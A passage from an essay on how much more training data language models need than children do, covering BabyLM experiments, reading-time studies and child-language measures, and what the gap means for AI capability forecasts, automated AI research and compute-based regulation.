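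Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM and related experiments have neither refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor shown that innate grammar is necessary. That seems right overall, but the argument looks considerably weaker for islands than for questions.

### Larger models predict reading times worse

Psychologists also use language models to study how adults read, and here too the largest models are not the best. People spend longer on words that they don't expect. Surprisal theory makes this precise:

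extra reading time = b × (−log p)

where p is the probability of the word in its context and b is a constant. Nobody can observe p in a reader's head, so researchers take it from a language model and check how well the result predicts recorded reading times.

For some years, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better, but Wilcox and colleagues describe how this relationship reversed. Oh and Schuler's *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...* (2023) and a 2024 study by another group found that many recent models predicted reading times worse than smaller ones did. In a second 2023 paper, Oh and Schuler found that the fit to reading times was best at about two billion training tokens. That is roughly 1.5 billion words, almost four times Frank's upper bound on the words a well-read 20-year-old has encountered, but 1/7,500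 of a 15-trillion-token training run.

One likely reason is that large models predict rare words better than readers do. Suppose a reader gives a technical term a probability of 1 in 1,000, while a model that has seen it in thousands of documents gives it 1 in 10. If each nat of surprisal adds 5 milliseconds of reading time, the reader slows down by about 35 milliseconds, but the model's probability implies a slowdown of only about 12. Large models also memorise long passages word for word, which readers seldom do.

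Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that models should have more human-like memory, both for their training text and for the words just before the current one. More recent results also favour limited models. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that models predict reading time better when their predictions resemble those of n-gram models, which use only the last few words. Another 2026 paper reports that models predict better when they match the reader's experience.

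The n-gram result is awkward for anyone who wants a single model of human language. Pure n-gram models scored zero on "a lovely three weeks" and did poorly on the rules in the table, so a model can evidently resemble human readers in its word-by-word predictions while capturing little grammar. Surprisal also matches reading times badly when a sentence is ungrammatical or implausible. Reading times are therefore a good reason to use smaller models for studying prediction, but they provide little evidence about how anyone learned the language.

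### Proof of concept or model of the child?

Bazin and colleagues distinguish two ways of using language models to study children. A model can be a proof of concept, which shows that some kind of learning is possible, or an attempt at reverse engineering, which is meant to carry out the same computation as the child. Much of the dispute arises because the two sides have different uses in mind.

Wilcox and colleagues defend both uses, provided the models are human-scale. They want standard corpora that resemble children's input, and openly available models trained on them. They think the first BabyLM competition showed that models can learn robust generalisations from a human amount of text, though not yet by mechanisms plausible for people. Small corpora are also practical, because researchers can search them, remove sentences and retrain, as Misra and Mahowald did.

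Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, are more optimistic about language models in general. They treat them as model systems, somewhat as biologists treat fruit flies, and as working examples of the view that people learn grammar gradually from use. They don't expect language models to replace linguistic theory. Bazin and colleagues list Futrell and Mahowald among those who claim that language models refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. The child-scale results don't yet support that claim.

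Critics reply that similar output shows nothing about mechanism. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, argue that models resemble people only in what they produce. Children learn by interacting with others, through several senses, whereas the models learn from vast amounts of text, and writing is only a small part of what people do with language. Cuskley and her colleagues accept that models can be useful for testing specific hypotheses.

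Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, compare using language models to study how children learn with using aeroplanes to study birds. They add that a network nobody can interpret falls short of a scientific theory because it predicts without explaining. They also argue that we need a theory of human ability before we can decide whether a model matches it.

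The comparison with aeroplanes is apt, but models can still serve as proofs of concept. An aeroplane shows that flight is possible without flapping wings, whatever it leaves out about birds. It can't show that a bird's muscles are strong enough to fly another way, because its engines are far more powerful. A model trained on trillions of words has the same weakness as evidence about children, because it gets far more data than they do. Training a model on a child-scale amount of data removes that weakness. The critics are right that a model's success doesn't reveal how children learn, but it can still show that something is learnable from the data the model was given.

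Bazin and colleagues also argue against treating the models as copies of the child. If they were, they should learn better from what children hear than from Wikipedia, but studies show no consistent pattern. In experiments by Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, the better type of text depended on the rule being learned. At 50 million words, GPT-2 models trained on the child-like corpus with its direct evidence scored 75 per cent on "wanna", against 51 per cent for those trained on Wikipedia. On question formation, the Wikipedia models scored about 5 points higher. This looks more like sensitivity to which constructions a corpus contains than adaptation to being spoken to.

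### Measuring "the" and "a" as child researchers do

Scores on minimal pairs are hard to compare with young children's abilities, because two-year-olds can't reliably judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Researchers usually study what children say instead. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (Vázquez Martínez and Yang, 2026) applied two measures of this kind to models, using recordings of 12 English children aged two to three talking with their mothers.

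They tested the words "the" and "a". Wherever a child had used one of them before a noun, they gave the model the preceding conversation and the child's sentence, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "the" and "a". This tested the model on the same choices the child had made, in the same contexts.

The first measure, of form, tests whether a speaker combines either word freely with any noun or has memorised phrases such as "the bathroom". Researchers count the share of nouns that occur with both words. It is only about 25 per cent for these children, which might suggest memorisation. But many nouns occur only once or twice in a recording, and most have a favourite partner. On average, the favourite accounts for about 82 per cent of a noun's uses. If a speaker picks the word independently each time, a noun that occurs k times appears with both words with probability

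1 − 0.82^k − 0.18^k

This is zero for a noun that occurs once, about 30 per cent for two occurrences and 86 per cent for ten. Using a fuller version of this calculation, Vázquez Martínez and Yang found that a speaker who combined the words freely would be expected to reach about 24 per cent, almost exactly the children's figure.

The second measure, of function, is how often speakers switch between "a" and "the" when they repeat a noun the other person has just used. If a mother asks "Where's the ball?", her child should answer "The ball's under there", although "A ball's under there" is also grammatical. Sometimes the child should switch, as in answering "Do you want a biscuit?" with "The biscuit's broken". Adults talking to each other switched in 21.5 per cent of such exchanges, and the children in 22.6 per cent.

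Of 45 models, 30 passed the test of form, including some trained on 10 million words, roughly what these children had heard. None of those 10-million-word models passed the test of function. Two representative ones switched words about 43 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The only two models to pass both tests were RoBERTa-base, trained on 30 billion words, and an LTG-BERT model trained on 100 million.

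The abstract's claim that "some very large models" pass both tests is misleading. Vázquez Martínez and Yang tested no model with a billion parameters or more, and 100 million words is within BabyLM's limit, though it is five to ten times what the children had heard. Passing also means only that a model's results did not differ significantly from the benchmark. RoBERTa-base passed with a switching rate of 23.9 per cent, while a version of GPT-BERT trained on 100 million words failed with 24.7 per cent. With just 12 children, that difference is too small to support a conclusion about either model. The gap between 43 and 21.5 per cent is much more convincing.

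The same GPT-BERT model chose the child's word 90 per cent of the time. A model can therefore score well at picking the right word and still show a small but measurable difference in how it follows a conversation. Some of the models had probably also been trained on these recordings, which would make them look more childlike than they are.

### What a developmental model has to match

A language model can serve as a proof of concept if it reaches the right outcome from about as much evidence as a child gets. To model how children learn, it must also match their input, the course of their learning and the errors they make along the way.

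Matching a child's input takes more than limiting the number of words. Bazin and colleagues found that transcribed speech made up only about 19 per cent of the training text of the 2024 BabyLM winner, and that a 2025 winner's training text contained no child-directed speech, though both kept within the word limit. Whether models should train on the same text repeatedly is also unresolved. The BabyLM organisers justify several passes over the corpus by pointing out that people revisit their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that this makes a strong assumption about how children learn syntax.

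Child researchers have long judged whether a child has learned a form by the psychologist Roger Brown's criterion, which requires the child to produce it correctly in at least 90 per cent of the places that need it. As the work on "the" and "a" shows, the child must also use the form for the right purpose in conversation. The learner should also have human limits. Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, note that human languages generally lack rules based on simple word order, so a human-like learner should find such rules hard.

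The course of learning and the errors children make are harder for a model to match by accident, especially across languages. Vázquez Martínez and Yang point out that children learning Italian or Mandarin use grammatical subjects as adults do by about age two, while children learning English take until about four. English-speaking children also spend years saying things like "He eat cookies", an error that Spanish-speaking children rarely make. Researchers could train the same network design separately on speech to children in each language and see whether the same differences appear. A network that learned subjects later in English than in Italian, and dropped verb endings in English but not in Spanish, would be much stronger evidence about children than another high score on minimal pairs.

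## What does the gap imply for forecasts of AI capability?

Forecasters draw opposite conclusions from the data gap. Some infer that AI with a person's general abilities is far off, while others infer that there is a much cheaper way to build it that nobody has found yet. So far the gap has not stopped rapid progress on benchmarks. In the best-known quantitative forecast, a thousandfold change in the data a model needs moves the forecast date by only three to five years. The gap probably matters more for which jobs AI can take over, and for whether laws can identify powerful models by the computation used to train them.

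### Sample efficiency inside a forecast

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI with the methods of 2020. (Roughly, this means AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3 to 30 per cent a year.) She then asked when developers would be able to afford that much. Her main estimates use the formula

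training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the amount of experience a person would have in one second. Cotra's central value for F was 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴. A model of this size needs K × P^α data points, with α at about 0.8. H, the horizon, is the number of subjective seconds in each data point.

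Predicting text has a short horizon because each prediction can be checked within about a second, whereas someone who runs a company may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Cotra thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible, and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

She made six estimates and gave each a probability of being roughly right. She assigned the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that all six were too low.

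| Basis of the estimate | Median number of operations | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human lifetime, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Large network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| As many parameters as the genome has bytes, horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Large network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Large network, horizon of hours to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% |
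| Computation in all animal brains during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra's estimates already include the data gap. Cotra assumed that a person takes a billion seconds, about 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs 10²⁴ operations in that time. The short-horizon median for training a model is 10³¹ operations, which at 10¹⁶ a second corresponds to 10¹⁵ seconds of experience, or 32 million years. The model therefore performs ten times as many operations per second as the brain and needs a million times as much experience.

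Cotra doubted that the human figure was a good guide, partly because existing models needed so much more data than people. She estimated that GPT-3's training text amounted to about 100 lifetimes of non-stop reading. She raised the lifetime estimate a thousandfold to allow for less efficient methods, then raised it again by ruling out amounts of computation that companies could already afford.

The forecast also treats sample efficiency as an ability that the model may have to acquire. The long-horizon and genome estimates assume that transformative AI must learn new skills quickly, as people do, and that it gets this ability by practising learning. Each data point is then one attempt to learn a skill over months or years, which makes training very expensive.

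### What a thousandfold change does to the date

Suppose someone finds a method that reaches the same ability with a thousandth of the data, and that the model's size and horizon stay the same. By Cotra's formula, training then takes a thousandth of the computation. If the effective computation available to developers grows by a factor g each year, the forecast date comes sooner by

log(1,000) / log(g) years

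Effective computation is the number of operations adjusted for improvements in how well developers use them. According to Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown about 10.7-fold a year. The thousandfold saving equals 5.4 years of growth at the expected rate and 2.9 years at the measured rate. Even the full ratio of 115,000 between a model's text and a child's would equal only about nine years of growth at the expected rate and five at the measured rate.

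These shifts are small because growth is exponential and the forecast medians in the table span 13 powers of ten. Uncertainty about the horizon alone is at least as large as the data gap.

The calculation also assumes that the data exist. If a model needs a thousand times as much text as people have written, faster chips will not supply it, and the delay could be much longer than five years. Some savings in data, however, would not bring the date closer. A method that needs a thousandth of the data but does a thousand times as much processing on each item requires the same amount of training computation.

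### How the forecast has fared

Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, gives Cotra's main probabilities for transformative AI as 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. It is too early to know whether the forecast is right, but Alexander considers the 2050s too late, and in 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040.

Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. She expected methods to improve by about 30 per cent a year, but Alexander uses an estimate of 200 per cent. She said she had spent less time on this than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that by 2019 it took 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a leading program of 2012. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task,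 and later research found much slower progress on easy tasks than on hard ones.

He also reports that using the measured growth rates in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, moves the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2043 to 2030. AGI here means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

That result still depends on a guess about how much computation AGI needs. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that this is the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander answers that a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days falls near the middle of her estimates, and that using that model alone would barely change the date. This shows that the forecast is stable, but the middle estimate could still be wrong.

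Alexander also argues that recent models rule out the shortest horizons, since they can already do most tasks that take people seconds and still aren't AGI. This confuses two meanings of "horizon". Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in one training data point. The figures Alexander cites, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measure how long a person would need for tasks that a finished model can do. A model can learn from short data points and still complete long tasks. Current models get much of their knowledge from next-token prediction, and the best of them now complete some tasks that take people a day. If anything, this favours the shorter horizons in Cotra's range.

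### Efficiency in computation and efficiency in data

Published rates of algorithmic progress measure savings in computation, and sample efficiency can rise, fall or stay the same when computation is saved. A threefold improvement every year by this measure therefore does not imply that the data gap will close soon. If sample efficiency itself tripled every year, it would make up a factor of 115,000 in under eleven years.

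Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a new method that reaches the old level of performance with a third of the computation could do so in any of these ways:

| Parameters | Training text | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The same | A third as much | Three times higher |
| A third as many | The same | Unchanged |
| A tenth as many | 3.3 times as much | 3.3 times lower |

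The last row resembles what developers do when they train small models on a lot of text to make them cheap to run. Kim and colleagues did the opposite with their ensembles, using far more computation to reduce the amount of text needed.

Better data can also look like a better algorithm. If a developer removes the useless half of a corpus, the model may reach the same performance with half the tokens, even though it learns no more from each good sentence than before. According to a 2026 essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, it is quite plausible that a large fraction of measured "algorithmic progress" comes from better data in this way.

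In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says it is unclear whether sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years. One of his reasons is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that competitors can copy data by collecting a public model's answers, but can't copy hidden training tricks as easily. This evidence is indirect, because training methods also spread when researchers publish them or change employers.

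The BabyLM contest offers a cleaner comparison because it limits the training data and lets the method vary. Its best grammar scores have hardly risen since 2023, but it draws small teams with little computing power, so a large company that cared about sample efficiency might do much better.

Forecasts depend on where past gains came from. Suppose that better data and better methods each contribute a factor of 1.7 to the threefold yearly improvement. If developers then run out of ways to improve their data, effective computation grows 6.2-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, and a thousandfold increase takes 3.8 years instead of 2.9.

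### Can general ability arrive before the gap closes?

According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the data gap as evidence that AGI isn't near, because nobody knows how to close the gap.

One argument for this view is that some skills leave few records. Therapists rarely record their sessions because patients expect privacy. A trainee can learn from a modest number of cases, but a system that needs thousands of times as many has nowhere to get them. Another is that tasks change, and a system that learns as slowly as DeepMind's AlphaStar would always be behind. AlphaStar reached the top rank in the strategy game StarCraft II only after learning from about 18 years of recorded human play and then, by the essay's estimate, playing itself for 13,300 years. When an opponent tries something new, a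 good human player adjusts within a few games.

Poor sample efficiency is a serious obstacle to AI doing some jobs. Whether AGI requires better sample efficiency depends on what counts as general intelligence. If the term means the ability to learn new things from little data, AGI requires it by definition, but that doesn't settle how much work AI could do before then. If the term means the ability to do most human jobs, the claim that AGI requires better sample efficiency needs evidence that broad training cannot cover those jobs.

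Progress since 2025 counts against the strongest form of the view. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one score. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) reads it as showing steady progress from 2022 to 2024 and two to three times faster progress since then. Epoch AI's own *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, gives a smaller acceleration of about 90 per cent. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

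The index measures what finished models can do, however much data they needed, so it can rise whether or not sample efficiency improves. Its rise does show that capabilities can keep improving quickly while the gap remains. Sceptics in 2025 said that AI agents would need continual learning, the ability to keep what they learn on the job, before they became useful. Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning but found that agents had still become much better at programming, which he credits to more data, more computation and reinforcement learning.

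ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing sample efficiency. Its small games come without instructions, so players must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Scores depend on how many actions the system takes compared with people, who can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent for Astra on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

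This result is good evidence that trained models have become much quicker at learning in context when given an unfamiliar task, and it weakens the claim that they can't adapt to anything new. It doesn't show that pretraining needs less data. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much data it used to train Astra, and a developer could prepare a model for ARC-AGI-3 by training it on thousands of similar invented games.

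The score also depends heavily on the harness, the software around the model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. Changing how the software handles earlier moves made a difference of 37 points, which suggests that keeping track of a long game was a large part of the remaining difficulty. Even a long game is short compared with the year or more that a person spends learning a new job, and neither score measures learning over that length of time.

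### Is a much cheaper algorithm waiting to be found?

Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that current algorithms lack something fundamental, but he expects the missing algorithm to need little computing power. He guesses that AGI working at human speed will need roughly one consumer gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. If he is right, AGI could arrive suddenly, because whoever found the algorithm wouldn't have to wait for a new data centre. A large company could also adopt it quickly. One participant in the essay's online discussion notes that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became central to every leading model within one year, 2025.

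Byrnes says sample efficiency isn't his main reason for expecting this. He starts from an estimate of how much computing the brain does, so most of his argument would still hold if the data gap had some other explanation.

Cotra's figures allow a rough check on whether one GPU could train an AGI in a reasonable time. If the GPU performs 10¹⁴ operations a second and the brain performs 10¹⁵, the GPU would need about 320 years to do as much computing as a brain does in 32 years. A thousand GPUs would need about four months. So one GPU would be enough only if learning takes far less computing than Cotra estimates for the brain, as Byrnes believes it does.

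The 5 per cent she gave the lifetime estimate refers to methods available in 2020 or within a few years of effort, so it isn't an assessment of his view. One of her objections was that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model. That is a good argument about known algorithms, but it doesn't apply to undiscovered ones.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues instead that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons and familiar ingredients, such as earlier learning, larger networks and planning inside a learned model. It also argues that adding these ingredients to AI will usually take more computation. On this view, the gap is no reason to expect AGI from a home computer or to think that deep learning lacks some major ingredient.

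A better learning rule in the brain is unlikely to explain a gap of several powers of ten. Researchers have proposed several rules that real neurons could plausibly follow, but on current evidence none does as well on large models as backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each parameter should change. Many of them need repeated passes through the network or additional networks. They suit living cells, whose signals are slow and noisy, but computer chips don't have that limitation. The brain could still use a better rule that nobody has proposed.

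The claim that the gap "mostly dissolves" is too strong for language. The measured savings from known training methods account for about two of the gap's five orders of magnitude, and nobody has worked out how much of the rest comes from what children bring to the task. Training on cellular automata is the essay's main example of a method that saves both text and computation, but later work has undercut its advantage.

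The claim that learning from less data takes more computation has better support, since most known ways of saving data do more processing for each item. Byrnes rejects the underlying picture of the brain as an enormous language model, pointing out that brains keep learning, plan with a model of the world and have circuits that look nothing like a transformer's layers. A learner built on different principles might need less data and less computation. We can't settle this from the data gap, because a learner that needs little data may need either more computation or less.

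### Who can afford an inefficient learner?

Patel thinks a model is often worth training despite its poor sample efficiency. Nobody would pay to train a programmer who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming competent, but a model can go through this training once and then use what it learned in billions of sessions.

The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. The cost of having a model do a task once is

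(cost of data and training) / n + running cost

where n is the number of times the model does the task. Suppose that collecting examples and training on them costs $10 million, that each use costs $1 to run, and that a person charges $50. The model becomes cheaper after about 204,000 uses. If it needed only a hundredth of the data, and the fixed cost fell in proportion to $100,000, it would become cheaper after about 2,000. Better sample efficiency thus makes it worth automating tasks that are a hundred times rarer.

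It matters even more when the work keeps changing. If a task changes so much every month that training has to start again, the developer must recover the full $10 million in a month. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* likewise predicts that people will keep an economic advantage where automation would cost more than their wages and where the work changes faster than developers can retrain a model. But it predicts that AI could automate other jobs quickly, even if it stayed a hundred times less sample-efficient than people indefinitely.

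Patel argues that some occupations, including software engineering, bring unfamiliar problems every day. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than now, largely because AI makes their work more valuable. The bet is a useful test of his view because programming is where AI has improved most. Programmers can check automatically whether code works, which gives a model plenty of feedback to learn from.

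Measurements of AI's programming ability may understate what people gain from learning on the job. METR compares models with skilled people who have never seen the code. Wiblin suggests that an employee who knew the code well could finish some of the tasks in perhaps a tenth of the time. METR's rule of thumb is that a model that succeeds half the time at tasks of a given length always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts help with the tasks it sometimes completes, but a business still needs someone to do the ones it always fails.

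AI could therefore do a large share of economic work and still be poor at learning an unfamiliar job. The participant who noted how fast reinforcement learning spread in 2025 expects something close to this. They forecast that scaling current language models will lead to a limited form of AGI that learns deep skills slowly and so doesn't quickly become superintelligent.

### Could AI researchers solve the problem themselves?

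AI companies hope to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers find a more sample-efficient way to learn. Patel leaves open whether systems that lack human sample efficiency can do this. Forethought argues that they probably can, after a slowdown.

In its scenario, AI first matches human researchers by training on huge amounts of human writing and code about AI. It then improves AI software so fast that progress accelerates even without more chips, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. One product would be an algorithm that learns a job from as little data as a person needs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the algorithm could learn from more than 300 years of experience.

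A learning algorithm developed in a data centre might fail on ordinary work, but Forethought thinks this is unlikely because learning algorithms transfer better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind used the same algorithm, AlphaZero, to train networks for both games. Engineers developed the transformer for text and later found that it also worked for images and sound.

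Forethought expects poor sample efficiency to slow the process early on. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of explanations and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, only a few AI-written reports will describe it, and a system that needs many examples to learn won't learn much from those reports. It would first have to generate a large, varied set of examples. Better training data will also be harder to produce once AI surpasses the experts who now supply it.

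These obstacles needn't stop progress from accelerating. Suppose going from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI would take four months, and going from there to superintelligence would take one month. If a shortage of data made each step take 50 per cent longer, the first would take six months and the second about six weeks. The second step would still be much faster. Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

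The example works only if both steps are slowed by the same factor. If the new methods were so far from anything in the training data that the later step took six times as long, both steps would take six months and progress wouldn't accelerate. Forethought assumes that every new paradigm is about equally hard to learn, but the written record can only become less relevant as research moves away from it.

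A commenter on the essay worries that accelerating progress might be impossible before AI reaches roughly human sample efficiency. Research requires judgement about which ideas are promising, and people build that judgement from a small number of experiments. Patel expects poor sample efficiency to hurt most in this kind of unfamiliar work.

Forethought accepts that a shortage of data could delay the automation of research. It is also unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human sample efficiency, and looks to in-context learning, synthetic data and new paradigms as other routes. Anthropic says that its Claude models now write 80 per cent of its code, but as Wiblin points out, programming is only part of AI research and takes up a shrinking share of researchers' time. The plan is plausible, but poor sample efficiency could do the most damage at its first step, automating research.

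### Laws that count operations

Several laws use training computation to decide which models need extra safeguards. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a threshold is easy to check before anyone has tested the model, but it works only if dangerous abilities take a lot of computation.

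Ordinary algorithmic progress weakens a fixed compute threshold whether or not sample efficiency improves. If methods improve threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. The most advanced models may still exceed the threshold, because developers keep using more computation, but models that match today's best with less computation will fall below it.

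Closing the data gap could make compute thresholds either more or less effective. If sample-efficient learning requires ensembles, replay and planning, the most capable learners will use more computation than today's models and will therefore exceed the thresholds. For this reason, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes that governing AI through computation will probably stay relevant, at least for training. It is less confident about running finished models, which might fit on a home computer.

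If Byrnes is right, an AGI could be trained without reaching the European or Californian threshold. Even Cotra's unadjusted figure for a human lifetime, 10²⁴ operations, is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. The essay replies that training an AGI is unlikely to come within a factor of a thousand of what the best consumer GPU can do, but this doesn't remove the risk. A thousand GPUs at 10¹⁴ operations a second perform only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, still below both thresholds.

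A model that learned efficiently after its release could pick up a dangerous skill from a small amount of data that its developer had never seen, so the computation used before release would be a weaker guide to what it might later do. The European law partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including how well the model can adapt to learn new tasks.
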